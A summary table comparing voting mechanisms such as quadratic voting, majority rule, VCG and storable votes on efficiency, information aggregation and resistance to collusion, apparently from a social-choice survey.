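| QV | Loss vanishes in large groups (proof); beats majority rule in small ones (experiment) | Loses at most 5% in Weyl's examples, though larger losses are possible (examples) | A less informed voter may decide, if votes are whole and ties do harm (proof) | Can lose nearly everything (examples); about equal to majority rule in groups of three (experiment) | Small secret groups can win lopsided votes; defection protects balanced ones (examples) |
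| Majority rule, everyone votes | Loses about 10% if values follow a bell curve (proof) | Loses anything from nothing to nearly everything in Weyl's examples (examples) | Nearly always right in large groups with independent errors (proof) | Works if the uninformed majority can vote safely without the facts (examples) | Allies gain no extra votes, but bribing non-voters pays (examples) |
| Majority rule, costly turnout | Loss vanishes as turnout dwindles (proof) | Underdogs turn out more (proof) | | | |
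| Linear voting | The keenest voter decides (proof, for a market in votes) | | Never worse than QV for two voters, if votes are whole and ties always do harm (proof) | | |
| VCG | Always right, but destroys money (proof) | No effect (proof) | | Rejects a needed safeguard (examples) | Two voters can win for nothing (proof) |
| Expected externality | Always right if the organiser knows the distribution (proof) | The right charge is undefined (examples) | | | Two voters can win a lopsided vote for almost nothing (examples) |
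| Storable votes | Better than majority rule in several large-group cases (proof); no significant difference in California (experiment) | Better than majority rule if no option is the favourite (proof) | | | |
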